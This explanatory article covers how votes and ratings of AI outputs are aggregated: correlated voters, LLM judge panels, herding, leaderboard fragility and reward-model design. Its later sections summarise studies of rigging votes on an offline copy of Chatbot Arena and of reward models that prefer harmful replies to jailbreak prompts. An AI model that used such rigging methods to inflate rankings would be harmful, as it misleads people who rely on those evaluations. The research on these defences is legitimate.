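Some guarantee is still possible when an operator knows only the average competence and the correlations between pairs. Ladha published one in 1992. In the form that Arrhenius and Markström give, d is the expected number of right votes minus n/2, and σ² is the variance of the number of right votes, including all covariances:

P(majority right) ≥ d² / (σ² + d²)

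For 101 independent voters with p = 0.6, d is 10.1 and σ² is 24.24, so the guaranteed chance of a correct majority is at least 81%, and the real chance is 98%. With 1,000 votes and a correlation of 0.01, the guarantee is 79%. With a correlation of 0.05, it falls to 45%, which is too low to show that the majority does better than a single voter, who is right 60% of the time.

Negative correlation strengthens the guarantee because it reduces σ². In an extreme case, exactly 51 of 101 voters are right about every output, but a different 51 each time. The majority is then always right. The number of right votes never varies, so σ² is zero and the formula also gives 100%. Arrhenius and Markström offer this as a case where the guarantee is far too pessimistic, which seems to be a slip.

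In another model, votes are correlated because many voters follow the same opinion leader, which can be any outside source, such as a popular review, a fact-checking site, or a chatbot that raters consult before voting. Each voter copies the leader's verdict with probability π and otherwise relies on private judgement. Boland, Proschan and Tong introduced the model in 1989, and *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) connects it to ordinary measures of correlation.

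If the leader is exactly as competent as the voters, the correlation between two votes is π², because the votes are linked only when both voters follow the leader. If each voter has a 10% chance of following the leader, the correlation is 0.01. With a 22% chance, it is about 0.05.

When the leader is wrong, a share (1 − π)p of voters is still right. If that share is above half, the majority of a large group is right too. With p = 0.6 and π = 0.1, the share is 54% when the leader is wrong and 64% when the leader is right, so the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows, even though the effective number of votes can't exceed 100. With π = 0.25, only 45% are right when the leader is wrong, so the majority of a large group repeats every one of the leader's mistakes.

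Karge gives the general condition for the theorem to survive, with Δp as the margin by which voters privately favour the right verdict over the wrong one:

π < Δp / (1 + Δp)

For p = 0.6, the margin is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the limit is one voter in six, or a correlation of about 0.028. Beyond it, the majority's chance of being right approaches the leader's 60% as the number of voters grows. Ladha's guarantee for an unlimited number of voters also falls to 60% at this correlation. The opinion-leader model only just meets that guarantee, so no better one is possible from average competence and pairwise correlation alone.

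A more accurate leader raises the cap on the majority's accuracy but makes that cap harder to detect. Suppose a quarter of voters follow a leader who is right 90% of the time. The majority of a large group is then also right 90% of the time, and the correlation between votes is only 0.026, compared with 0.0625 when the leader is right 60% of the time. The votes look more independent because the leader is seldom wrong, but the majority is still wrong whenever the leader is.

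Similarly, Braha and de Aguiar describe later work showing that when voters depend on a few imperfect sources, adding voters cannot make the group more reliable than those sources. They also cite Marcus Pivato's more hopeful 2017 proof that large groups can still find the truth if the average covariance between voters shrinks as the group grows. This condition holds when voters share opinions only within their own communities and new voters keep coming from new communities. It can fail when voters see earlier votes or coordinate with one another.

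### How often whole panels are wrong

Some operators replace human voters with panels of language models, which makes shared errors easier to measure. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators.

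The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as its best member (71.8%), whereas Kohli's simulation of independent judges predicted about 94%. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the pairs, while independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one pair in the whole set. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

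Using models from different companies did little to restore independence. Pairs of models from the same company had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

Kohli also made a rough estimate for people by drawing ten human labels for each item. On three sets of items, the ten labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16. If those correlations held for larger groups, even thousands of annotators would be worth no more than 6 to 12 independent ones.

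This estimate calls for caution because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and treated the annotators as interchangeable, so the analysis could not reveal groups with shared opinions. Kohli also defined the majority label as correct, even though the effective number of votes was low. The experiment therefore measures how much annotators' departures from the majority label overlap, but it cannot detect a mistake that most annotators made.

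Sasahara and colleagues simulated how often an entire panel of 14 AI advisers would be wrong if each adviser was right 70% of the time. The advisers were synthetic, not real models. A program generated 400,000 synthetic items for each setting. For each item, it gave every adviser a hidden score, part of which all advisers shared, and counted an adviser as right if the score fell below a fixed cutoff.

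| Correlation between hidden scores | How often all 14 advisers were wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 (calculated, not simulated) | About 1 item in 20 million |
| 0.2 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.5 | About 1 in 66 |

The correlations in the table are between the simulated scores. When those scores are converted into right and wrong verdicts, the correlations between votes are roughly 0.12 and 0.32. The results also depend on how the simulated scores are distributed, because panels with the same vote correlation can be unanimously wrong at different rates. They illustrate how quickly unanimous error can become common, but they are not estimates for human voters or any deployed system.

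Unusually little disagreement can be a sign that voters are making the same mistakes. With 14 independent advisers, at least two would take each side on about 95% of items. In the simulation, that happened on 82.5% of items at the lower correlation and 63% at the higher one. An operator who knows how accurate the voters are could compare the observed rate of disagreement with the rate expected from independent voters. But easy questions and differences in competence can also reduce disagreement, and the comparison doesn't show which side is right.

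### Why the winner is overrated

Operators often collect votes on many outputs and keep the one with the highest score. That score is likely to be too high, even if every vote is honest, because an output is more likely to come first when random error has raised its score.

Suppose ten answers are equally good, each with a long-run approval of 60%, and each receives 100 independent votes. The standard error of each score is 4.9 percentage points. On average, the largest of ten independent, normally distributed errors is 1.54 standard errors above zero, so the top-scoring answer will appear to have about 68% approval on average. New votes on that answer would average 60%.

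Correlation among the voters on a single answer makes the overrating worse. One answer's voters may have read a flattering review, for example, while another's read a hostile one. If these influences are random and separate for each answer, the winner's average score is approximately:

| Votes per answer | Independent votes | Correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 77% |

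Ten times as many votes nearly eliminate the overrating when votes are independent, but barely reduce it when the correlation is 0.05.

Correlation between the scores of different answers has the opposite effect. If the same generous people judge all ten answers, their generosity raises every score and cancels out when the operator compares them. If each score's standard error stayed at 4.9 points, a correlation of 0.5 between the ten scores would reduce the average overrating from 7.5 points to 5.3.

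Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured the effect with exam questions instead of votes. They compared eight configurations of one language model using 64 questions. When every configuration answered all 64, the highest score exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by 3.09 points on average. When each answered a different eight, the excess was 18.87 points.

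Sharing the questions helped because each configuration answered eight times as many, which alone would reduce the noise by a factor of about 2.8, and because an unusually easy or hard set affected all the configurations together. For votes, the result favours having the same 64 people judge all eight outputs over having eight different people judge each one, although this requires 512 judgements instead of 64.

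Viakhirev and colleagues also prove a limit on the average overrating when the noise averages zero. For M outputs with independent noise, the limit is √((M − 1) / 2M) times √V, where V is the sum of the scores' noise variances. For the ten answers with 100 independent votes each, this is 10.4 points, compared with the 7.5 points expected from normally distributed noise. If the scores may be correlated, but never negatively, the limit rises to (M − 1) / M times √V, or 13.9 points. This higher limit covers unusual patterns of dependence, and shared noise still usually reduces the overrating.

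These limits apply only to noise, so they don't cover an output that wins because most voters share a mistake. Suppose nine of the ten answers are correct and have a long-run approval rate of 60%, while the tenth is fluent but false and has a rate of 65%. The false answer ranks first about 35% of the time with 100 independent votes per answer, and practically every time with 10,000.

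## How far do copied or coordinated votes move a ranking?

Voters can make the same mistake without seeing one another's votes. When a site publishes votes as they come in, people can also copy them, which researchers call herding. A few early votes can then influence many later ones.

### How one early vote can grow

Suppose a public help page lists two AI-written answers, A and B, sorted by helpful minus unhelpful votes. The answers are equally good, and 60% of readers would approve of either. One stray helpful vote for A can start a loop:

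1. A's displayed score rises to 1, and A moves above B.
2. More people read A, because many readers stop after the first answer.
3. Some of them judge A more kindly, because they can see that someone else approved of it.
4. Their votes raise A's score further and help keep it on top.

Step 2 is an effect of position and step 3 is herding, and they distort the votes differently. Suppose scores don't sway anyone, but 1,000 visitors read A and only 250 go on to read B. A receives 600 helpful and 400 unhelpful votes, for a score of +200, while B receives 150 and 100, for a score of +50. A leads by 150 points even though every vote was honest. Ranking by the share of helpful votes would correct this by tying the two answers at 60%.

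Now suppose that everyone reads both answers, but A's early lead persuades one in ten of those who would have rejected it to approve instead. A's share rises from 60% to 64%. Counting the votes differently can't recover the 60%, because the votes have changed.

### Position without the score

In August 2009, Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, stopped listing answers with equal scores by age and began listing them in random order, which created a natural test of position. According to *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019), users were up to 30% more likely to choose an older answer when it came first than when the order was random. The tied answers displayed the same score, so the score can't explain the difference. The preference for the first answer also grew with the number of answers on the page. An earlier study that apparently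 pooled all the data found no significant effect.

Other comparisons don't separate the effect of position from the effect of quality. *Consumers and Curators* (2017) reports that Reddit users were about four times as likely to interact with the top post as with the tenth, but good posts also tend to be voted to the top.

Some of what looks like copying may be caused by the order in which items appear. *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals* (2014) describes an earlier experiment in which order alone could explain much of the unpredictability that researchers had attributed to social influence. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) cites a finding that visible signs of popularity affected an item's success about half as much as its position and content did.

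### Adding one random vote

In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested the effect of a comment's score by itself. Over five months, they randomly added one positive vote to some of 101,281 comments on a news-aggregation site and one negative vote to others. Glenski and Weninger note in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) that the site ranked comments by recency, so an extra vote changed a comment's score but not its place on the page.

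The next viewer was 32% more likely to vote favourably on a comment with an extra positive vote than on an untreated one, according to MIT News. Comments with the extra vote also had final ratings 25% higher on average.

An extra negative vote attracted more negative votes, but it also prompted other readers to correct it with positive ones, and the two effects cancelled out in the long run. Duncan Watts, who had run earlier experiments on social influence, suggested that the asymmetry would be easier to explain if the site's readers tended to vote positively in general. Herding appeared in politics, culture and society, and business, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news.

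A higher rating could mean that readers changed their opinions or that different readers voted. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the researchers could separate the two because they observed the same users repeatedly and knew when those users had abstained. The extra votes increased voting overall, and the researchers found little evidence that they attracted a particular type of voter, but the share of positive votes changed within groups of users. Taylor concludes that changed opinions account for at least a significant part of the effect.

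On Reddit, votes affect both the scores of posts and comments and the order in which they appear. Every two minutes from September 2013 to January 2014, a program run by Glenski and Weninger picked the newest post and randomly assigned it an upvote, a downvote or no vote, with equal probability. It cast any vote after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later, it recorded the post's score and subtracted its own vote. A second program did the same with new comments on a fast-rising post.

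| Experiment | Order on the page | Final score after one upvote | Final score after one downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| News-site comments | By recency | 25% higher | No lasting change |
| Reddit posts | By votes | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Reddit comments | By votes within each thread | No significant change in the average | 37% lower |

The effect on posts was concentrated among a few very successful ones. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015) found that an extra upvote made a post 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000, but the median post still ended with a score of 2. The paper estimates that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they see. A typical post therefore gets so few votes that a single one can greatly affect its ranking.

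Glenski and Weninger attribute most of the gain to visibility. Most votes on Reddit are upvotes, so a post that more people see tends to gain points even if its score doesn't influence how they vote.

Visibility may also explain why a downvote did lasting harm on Reddit but not on the news site. Readers can correct an unfair downvote only if they see the comment. Reddit showed 200 comments by default, so a single downvote could hide a comment in a long discussion. Glenski and Weninger suggest this explanation but couldn't test it because they didn't record the comments' positions.

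The result for comments is also less reliable than the result for posts. The three groups of posts were almost equal in size, as expected from random assignment with equal odds. The comment experiment had 35,704 upvoted, 31,830 downvoted and 28,952 untreated comments, and equal odds would almost never produce differences that large. Something else must have influenced which group each comment ended up in, and it may have influenced the scores too.

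### When later votes correct early ones

Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, calculate what copying does in the long run. In their model, each person sees the average rating so far, x, and combines it with a private opinion, r:

rating = wx + (1 − w)r

The weight w is 0 for someone who ignores the average and 1 for someone who repeats it. The same formula works for binary votes if w is the chance that a voter copies a randomly chosen earlier vote instead of following a private opinion.

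If w is unrelated to r, the average eventually reaches the mean of people's private opinions, because independent votes move it towards that mean and copied votes only repeat the existing average. But this can be slow. Suppose 60% of readers privately approve of an answer, but its first ten votes are all helpful. After 1,000 votes, the expected share of helpful votes is 0.4 percentage points too high if nobody copies, 4 points too high if everyone copies half the time, and 25 points too high if everyone copies nine times in ten.

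If people with one opinion copy more than people with the other, the average never fully recovers. With μ as the mean private opinion, its long-run value is:

μ − Cov(w, r) / (1 − average w)

Suppose that, of every 100 readers, 60 approve and copy earlier votes 20% of the time, while 40 disapprove and copy 50% of the time. On average, 48 approving readers and 20 disapproving ones vote independently, so the long-run share of helpful votes is 48/68, or 71%, rather than 60%. The share would be the same if the copiers had not voted. The size of this shift can differ between outputs, so copying can also reverse their ranking.

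Early votes can permanently decide the result if people defer more to the average vote when it is far from their own opinion. Suppose half of all readers privately approve of an answer. They vote honestly unless at least 70% of the existing votes disagree with them. In that case, they copy a random earlier vote 80% of the time. The share of helpful votes can then settle at 17%, 50% or 83%, depending on the early votes.

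In a simulation with 10,000 raters, Kontalexi and colleagues found that the average could settle at either of two such resting points, depending on the order in which the same raters voted. They also present a proof that this can't happen when people defer less to a distant average. A figure caption describes the simulated raters as deferring in that way, which contradicts the proof, so the caption is probably a mistake. The work is purely theoretical and doesn't show which kind of deference is more common among real voters.

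### What carries over to AI outputs

The randomized experiments used human-written text, but the feedback loop requires only a visible score or an order that depends on votes, so a public page that ranks AI-written answers has the same weakness. The effects may differ in size. Readers may rely more on other people's votes when an answer is fluent and they can't check it themselves, but none of these experiments tested that.

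Thumbs votes in a chat assistant are private, so they can't move a reply up a public list. They may still affect other users if the company trains a model on them. Position can also matter if an assistant offers several drafts or suggestions and people favour the first.

Arena's ranking is public, but with the models' names hidden, voters can't follow it unless they recognise a model from its style.

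### Estimating the votes without the influence

Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, try to remove herding and position effects from votes that people have already cast. Their method estimates how people would have voted if every answer had appeared in the same place with the same earlier votes. It models each vote as:

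P(helpful) = σ(q + hS + b/(1 + D) + cL)

Here q is the answer's quality, S is the share of earlier votes that rated it helpful, D is its position on the page and L is its length relative to the other answers. The constants h and b measure how strongly a community responds to earlier votes and to position, and c measures the effect of length.

Suppose h and b are both 1, and two answers of the same length have a quality of 0. The first is at the top of the page with 90% helpful votes, so the next vote on it is helpful with probability σ(0.9 + 0.5), or 80%. The second is in fifth place with 50% helpful votes, so its probability is σ(0.5 + 0.17), or 66%. The program finds the values of q, h, b and c that best fit the recorded votes, with a penalty for extreme values.

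The method gives more weight to votes that go against what an answer's position and earlier votes would predict. In one small test, answers A and B each received three upvotes, but A was always shown first and B second. B's estimated quality was higher, at 0.486 against 0.466 for A. In another test, each answer received three upvotes and three downvotes. A's downvotes all came after its upvotes, while B's votes alternated. A scored lower, at −0.146 against −0.118, because its downvotes went against a more favourable majority.

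Liu and colleagues then applied the method to the 120 largest Stack Exchange communities. Nobody knows the true quality of those answers, so they used two substitutes, the sentiment of readers' comments and helpfulness scores from the language model GPT-4o. On the politics site, they measured how closely each ranking agreed with each substitute, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

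| Ranking method | Comment sentiment | GPT-4o's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Upvotes minus downvotes | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Earlier model that corrects for herding | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Counterfactual Voting Adjustment | 0.17 | 0.26 |

By this measure, the new method beat both alternatives in about three quarters of the communities, whichever substitute the researchers used. The agreement was still weak, and the two tests were not independent, because GPT-4o also read the comments when it judged an answer. An answer's score and position may also influence the people who comment on it, just as they influence voters.

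In another test, the researchers generated artificial votes from their new model, so they knew each answer's true quality. Agreement between the new model's ranking and the true order ranged from 0.36 to 0.56 across eight representative communities, compared with 0.26 to 0.48 for ranking by upvotes minus downvotes. The earlier model did almost as well, even though the artificial votes followed the new model's assumptions.

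The method assumes that an answer's perceived quality affects the next vote but not the earlier ones. This is a major weakness, because quality is usually why a good answer has a high share of helpful votes. If the method attributes too much of that agreement to herding, it will underrate answers that deserved their votes. The data also omit people who read an answer without voting, so the method can't account for them.

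### Hidden scores and random order

An operator can instead prevent the influence by hiding scores until people have voted and listing outputs in random order. Glenski and Weninger describe an experiment by Lerman and Hogg in which random order produced the least biased ratings, while ranking by popularity produced very inconsistent outcomes. However, random order shows people more uninteresting material, and they may lose interest.

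Public votes can also help a small group find good material. Celis, Krafft and Kobe tested this in *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems* (2016), using simulated online courses in programming and art. Ten participants in each course wrote explanations, and groups of 25 others voted for the good ones. One group saw the explanations in random order with no vote counts. Three groups saw the counts, with the most popular explanations at the top. The researchers then showed each group's top two explanations to 100 new learners, who took a test and rated their own knowledge before and after the course.

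Learners reported significantly greater improvement when public voting had selected their explanations. Their test scores were also higher on average, but not significantly. Professors who graded the explanations independently could not distinguish the quality of those selected by public votes from those selected by hidden votes. The study gives reason not to assume that hidden votes always select better content, but it doesn't show that herding improves accuracy. The public groups had both visible counts and a different order, so the study can't separate their effects. With only 25 voters, concentrating attention on a few promising explanations may also help more than it would with thousands.

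An operator could combine the two approaches by showing a random 10% of visitors a shuffled page without scores and the rest a page that lists the most popular outputs first. If the 10% cast 2,000 votes, a ranking based only on those votes would be free of herding and of any systematic advantage from position.

### Coordinated votes on a leaderboard

Hiding scores doesn't stop people who have agreed beforehand how to vote. Their votes are perfectly correlated, so a hundred of them contain no more information than one, but a simple count includes them all. If 100 coordinated "helpful" votes join 1,000 honest votes with 60% approval, approval rises to 64%, an increase of more than twice the standard error of the honest votes.

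In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested vote rigging on an offline copy of the leaderboard, rebuilt from about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. They found that hundreds of manipulated votes could improve a model's rank. With 20,000 manipulated votes, a little over 1% of the total, models rose by about 4 to 10 places on average, depending on the rigging method. Adding 100,000 ordinary votes from other users reduced the gain by only about one place.

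The defences reduced the effect but did not remove it. Checks for unusual voting behaviour worked well against the simplest manipulation and less well against more careful attempts. At its strictest setting, a filter that discarded votes contradicting the models' past results reduced the gain from about 10 places to 6. Such a filter also discards honest votes that contradict past results, which would make it harder for an underrated model to rise.

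*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that roughly a thousand votes could alter Chatbot Arena's ranking if the site had no bot protection or other defences. The researchers worked with the site's developers. The developers already limited how fast people could vote and tried to detect malicious users, and they were adding logins and more bot checks. By the researchers' analysis, these defences make manipulation substantially more expensive. Both studies used offline simulations, so their figures don't show how many votes it would take to move today's Arena ranking.

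### How few votes separate the leaders

A leaderboard can depend on a handful of votes even if nobody has cheated. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Their program estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the whole ranking. The recalculation confirms the changes it reports, but the program may miss smaller sets that would also change the leader.

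| Collection | Judges | Votes removed to change the leader | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language models | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language models | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
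| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Removing just two votes from Chatbot Arena changed which model ranked first. In those votes, one version of GPT-4 had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets weigh heavily in Bradley–Terry scores, so without them that version overtook another version of GPT-4 to take first place.

The result is less alarming than it sounds. For a model with 5,000 votes and a typical win probability of about 70%, removing two upset losses raises its Bradley–Terry score by only about 0.002, while the score's standard error is about 0.03. A change that small can alter the leader only when the top two models are practically tied. Removing two votes at random would also be far less likely to change the leader than removing the two most influential ones.

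Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's ranking is more robust because it uses expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. It may also be more robust because it compares only six models, which may be further apart in quality. Their comparison with basketball supports this second explanation. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games, or about 0.02%, changes the top team, although nobody disputes who won those games. A top rank that changes this easily can therefore result from close competitors rather than poor judges.

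Careless voting can have a larger effect. Huang and colleagues cite a case study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. They recommend asking voters how confident they are and using prompts that distinguish better between models. Operators could also list models as tied when the votes don't show which is better. Arena partly does this by using confidence intervals, but Huang and colleagues still found cases where a model lost sole first place after a small share of votes was removed.

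## Does it help to weight voters or keep their disagreement?

Counting every vote equally wastes information if some voters are careful and others click almost at random. An operator who can link votes to voters can estimate how reliable each person is, even without knowing which outputs are good.

The standard method is a model that Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It gives each voter two error rates, one for rejecting good outputs and one for approving bad ones. Suppose someone presses "helpful" on 95% of good answers and 80% of bad ones. A helpful vote from this person is only 1.2 times as likely on a good answer as on a bad one, so it is weak evidence that the answer is good. An unhelpful vote is stronger evidence because it is four times as likely on a bad answer as on a good one.

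Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Voter Attribute Bias for Fair Opinion Aggregation*, describe how a program estimates the error rates and the true labels together. It usually works like this:

1. Label each output by majority vote.
2. Treat the labels as true and count how often each voter departed from them. This gives every voter's two error rates and the overall share of good outputs, ρ.
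3. Use those figures to recalculate the chance that each output is good.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the chances in place of the labels, until the figures stop changing.

The formula for step 3 is:

P(good | votes) = ρG / (ρG + (1 − ρ)B)

G is the probability of getting these votes if the output is good, and B is the probability of getting them if it is bad. Under the model, voters err independently, so G and B are each the product of the probabilities of the individual votes.

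Suppose two careful voters, Ana and Ben, are each right 90% of the time, and a careless one, Carl, is right 60% of the time. All three vote on 1,000 answers, half of them good, and each is equally accurate on good and bad answers. On average, their votes fall into these patterns:

| Who disagreed with the other two? | Answers | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 490 | 99% |
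| Carl | 330 | 98% |
| Ana | 90 | 60% |
| Ben | 90 | 60% |

The program's only input is the votes. Carl agrees with the majority on 67% of the answers, so that is his estimated accuracy after the first round. His estimate falls to 61% in the second round and 60% in the third, while the estimates for Ana and Ben go from 91% to 90%.

In this example, the model's verdict always matches the majority's, but the operator learns that 180 of the verdicts are little better than guesses, because Ana's and Ben's votes cancelled out and Carl's decided the verdict. In larger groups, the weights can change the verdict. If Ana votes "helpful" and five people as accurate as Carl vote "unhelpful", her vote multiplies the odds that the answer is good by 9, and theirs together divide those odds by only about 7.6, so the verdict is "helpful".

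### When the dissenters are right

The Dawid–Skene model fails when most voters make the same mistake. Suppose three ordinary readers and two experts vote on 1,000 answers, of which 500 are good, 300 are obviously bad and 200 are fluent but false. The experts judge every answer correctly. The three readers all approve the 200 fluent but false answers and judge the rest correctly.

The majority approves 700 answers, so step 1 labels 700 as good. In step 2, the readers match the labels perfectly, while each expert seems to have rejected 200 of the 700 good answers, an error rate of 29%. Step 3 leaves every label unchanged because the readers now appear to make no errors. The model rates the experts as the least reliable voters because they correctly rejected answers that the majority approved.

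A better starting point would not solve the problem, because the recorded votes are more probable under the wrong labels than under the right ones. The right labels imply that three people made the same 200 mistakes, while the wrong labels imply that only two did. If people err independently, three people making the same mistakes is much less likely.

Ueda and colleagues mention later versions of the model that allow for correlated votes. These can avoid counting three readers who think alike as three independent votes, but the votes alone don't show which side is right. To find that out, the operator needs some answers of known quality. Checking a random sample would show that the readers approve 40% of bad answers and the experts approve none, and the experts' rejections would then decide the result. The check works only if the sample contains fluent falsehoods and the checkers can recognise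 them.

### When there is no true label

The model also assumes that every output has one correct label, so it can give that label a high probability even when the vote is close, as Ueda and colleagues show. If ten voters are each right 90% of the time and split six to four, the model gives a 98.8% probability that the six are right. Four votes on each side cancel out, and each of the remaining two multiplies the odds by 9, which gives 81 to 1.

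Even for a factual question, that certainty is suspicious, because voters this accurate would split six to four on only about 1% of answers. If the question is whether a joke is too rude, the certainty is misplaced, because the operator needs to know that four people in ten object.

Ueda and colleagues therefore propose a "soft" version that estimates the share of people who hold each opinion while still allowing for unreliable voters. In a test with artificial votes, its estimates were off by 0.016 on average, compared with 0.414 for the original model. The raw share of votes was off by 0.021, so the soft version improved on it very little, even though the researchers had generated the votes from that version's assumptions. The soft version helped more when they added as many as 1,000 random voters, because its error grew much less than the raw share's.

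If opinion differs between groups, the result also depends on who is on the panel. Suppose an operator wants teachers and students to have equal influence over the rating of an AI-written explanation, but 80 students and 20 teachers vote. If 75% of the students and 25% of the teachers approve, the raw approval rate is 65%. As with reweighting by topic, the operator can correct this by weighting each vote by its group's intended share divided by its actual share. A student's vote gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and a teacher's gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so weighted approval is 50%.

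Ueda and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased whatever the mix of voters, as long as those who vote are typical of their group. Weighting also makes the result noisier, because so much depends on 20 people. In the example, the 100 weighted votes are about as precise as 64 equally weighted ones.

An alternative is to run the soft model separately for each group and average the results. In artificial data with 200 voters from one group and 400 from the other, simple weighting was more accurate than separate models with 100 items to judge, but less accurate with 150 or more. The researchers also used 18,528 answers to the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should save. They found no difference between the men's and women's answers, so they added one artificially and then removed half of the female voters. Simple weighting gave the most accurate results at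 every strength of the added difference. Each person answered only about ten questions on average, which is too few for a good estimate of individual reliability.

Both corrections handle only one attribute with two values, such as teacher or student, and somebody has to decide what a balanced panel is. Bridging, which Community Notes uses, avoids fixed demographic groups by looking for approval from people who usually disagree.

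### One reward model for people who want different things

Even a perfectly balanced panel's preferences have to be combined somehow. Developers usually fit a single Bradley–Terry reward model to everyone's choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that such a model ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by its average chance of being preferred to the other replies. The proof assumes unlimited votes, equally frequent comparisons between all pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give each reply any score.

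Suppose 60% of people prefer reply A to B and B to C, while 40% prefer B to C and C to A. The votes between each pair are:

| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives B the highest score, although a majority prefers A to either alternative. That may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks B last. But without C in the data, A would have scored higher than B, so the ranking of two replies can depend on which other replies the developers asked people to compare.

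A bigger problem is that the Borda count ignores how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that helps students apply to college in the United States. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. With invented values between 0 and 1, the situation could look like this:

| | Reply that mentions the grant | Reply that leaves it out |
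|---|---|---|
| Value to richer students (80%) | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Value to poorer students (20%) | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Average value | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Share of votes | 20% | 80% |

Mentioning the grant is better on average, because it greatly helps the students who need it and only slightly bothers the rest. But if everyone votes for the reply that is better for them, the reply that mentions the grant loses four to one. The reward model then gives higher scores to replies that leave the grant out, and training makes the chatbot less likely to mention it.

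Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even when people disagree, the Borda count ranks replies in the same order as their average value if individual differences are equally large and equally random for every reply. The two orders differ when some replies matter enormously to a few people. They also prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited votes. They say that giving less weight to extreme preferences can be a safeguard, because catering to a small group with extreme views could be dangerous.

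They propose keeping the disagreement inside the reward model by having it predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. The range is wide when different people would judge the reply differently. They tested this on Anthropic data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one, without giving the model information about which standard each rater had used. In one version of the method, the replies themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The lower figure for the combined data reflects the raters' different standards.

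The researchers then gave reward models pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher than the safe one in 25% of cases. The best of the new models did so in 13%, while its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. But the 13% figure depended on scoring each reply by the very bottom of its predicted range. When the researchers used the average of the range instead, the same model scored the harmful reply higher in 32% of cases. Recording disagreement made the cautious scoring rule possible, but the researchers still had to choose it.

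### How much average value can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how badly a method can serve people on average. Distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means the method could deliver as little as half the best achievable average value.

Their central result makes these assumptions:

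- Every reply has a value between 0 and 1 for each person, and the aim is a high average.
- Each person has a separate Bradley–Terry model, so they choose a over b with probability σ(β(u(a) − u(b))), where u is the value to that person. The constant β is the same for everyone and sets how reliably people choose what they value more.
- Each voter comes at random from the population and makes one comparison.
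- The number of voters is unlimited.

When there are many possible replies, no method can then guarantee a distortion below:

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

| β | Chance of choosing a reply worth 1 over a reply worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

The bound gets worse as voters become more reliable, because the noise in their votes reveals how strongly they feel. Someone who slightly prefers A will sometimes choose B, but someone who strongly prefers A almost never will. If everybody always chose their favourite, weak and strong preferences would produce the same votes.

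The proof uses an example with β = 5 in which a small minority has a strong preference. 20% of people value reply A at 1 and every other reply at 0. The other 80% value A at 0 and every other reply at 0.1. A's average value is therefore 0.20, and every other reply's is 0.08. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but it moves each person's probability of choosing A only about four times as far from 50%, because that probability can't exceed 100%. The majority is four times as large, so A gets almost exactly half the votes against every other reply. Comparisons between the other replies are evenly split too, so the votes don't show that A is 2.5 times as good as the rest on average.

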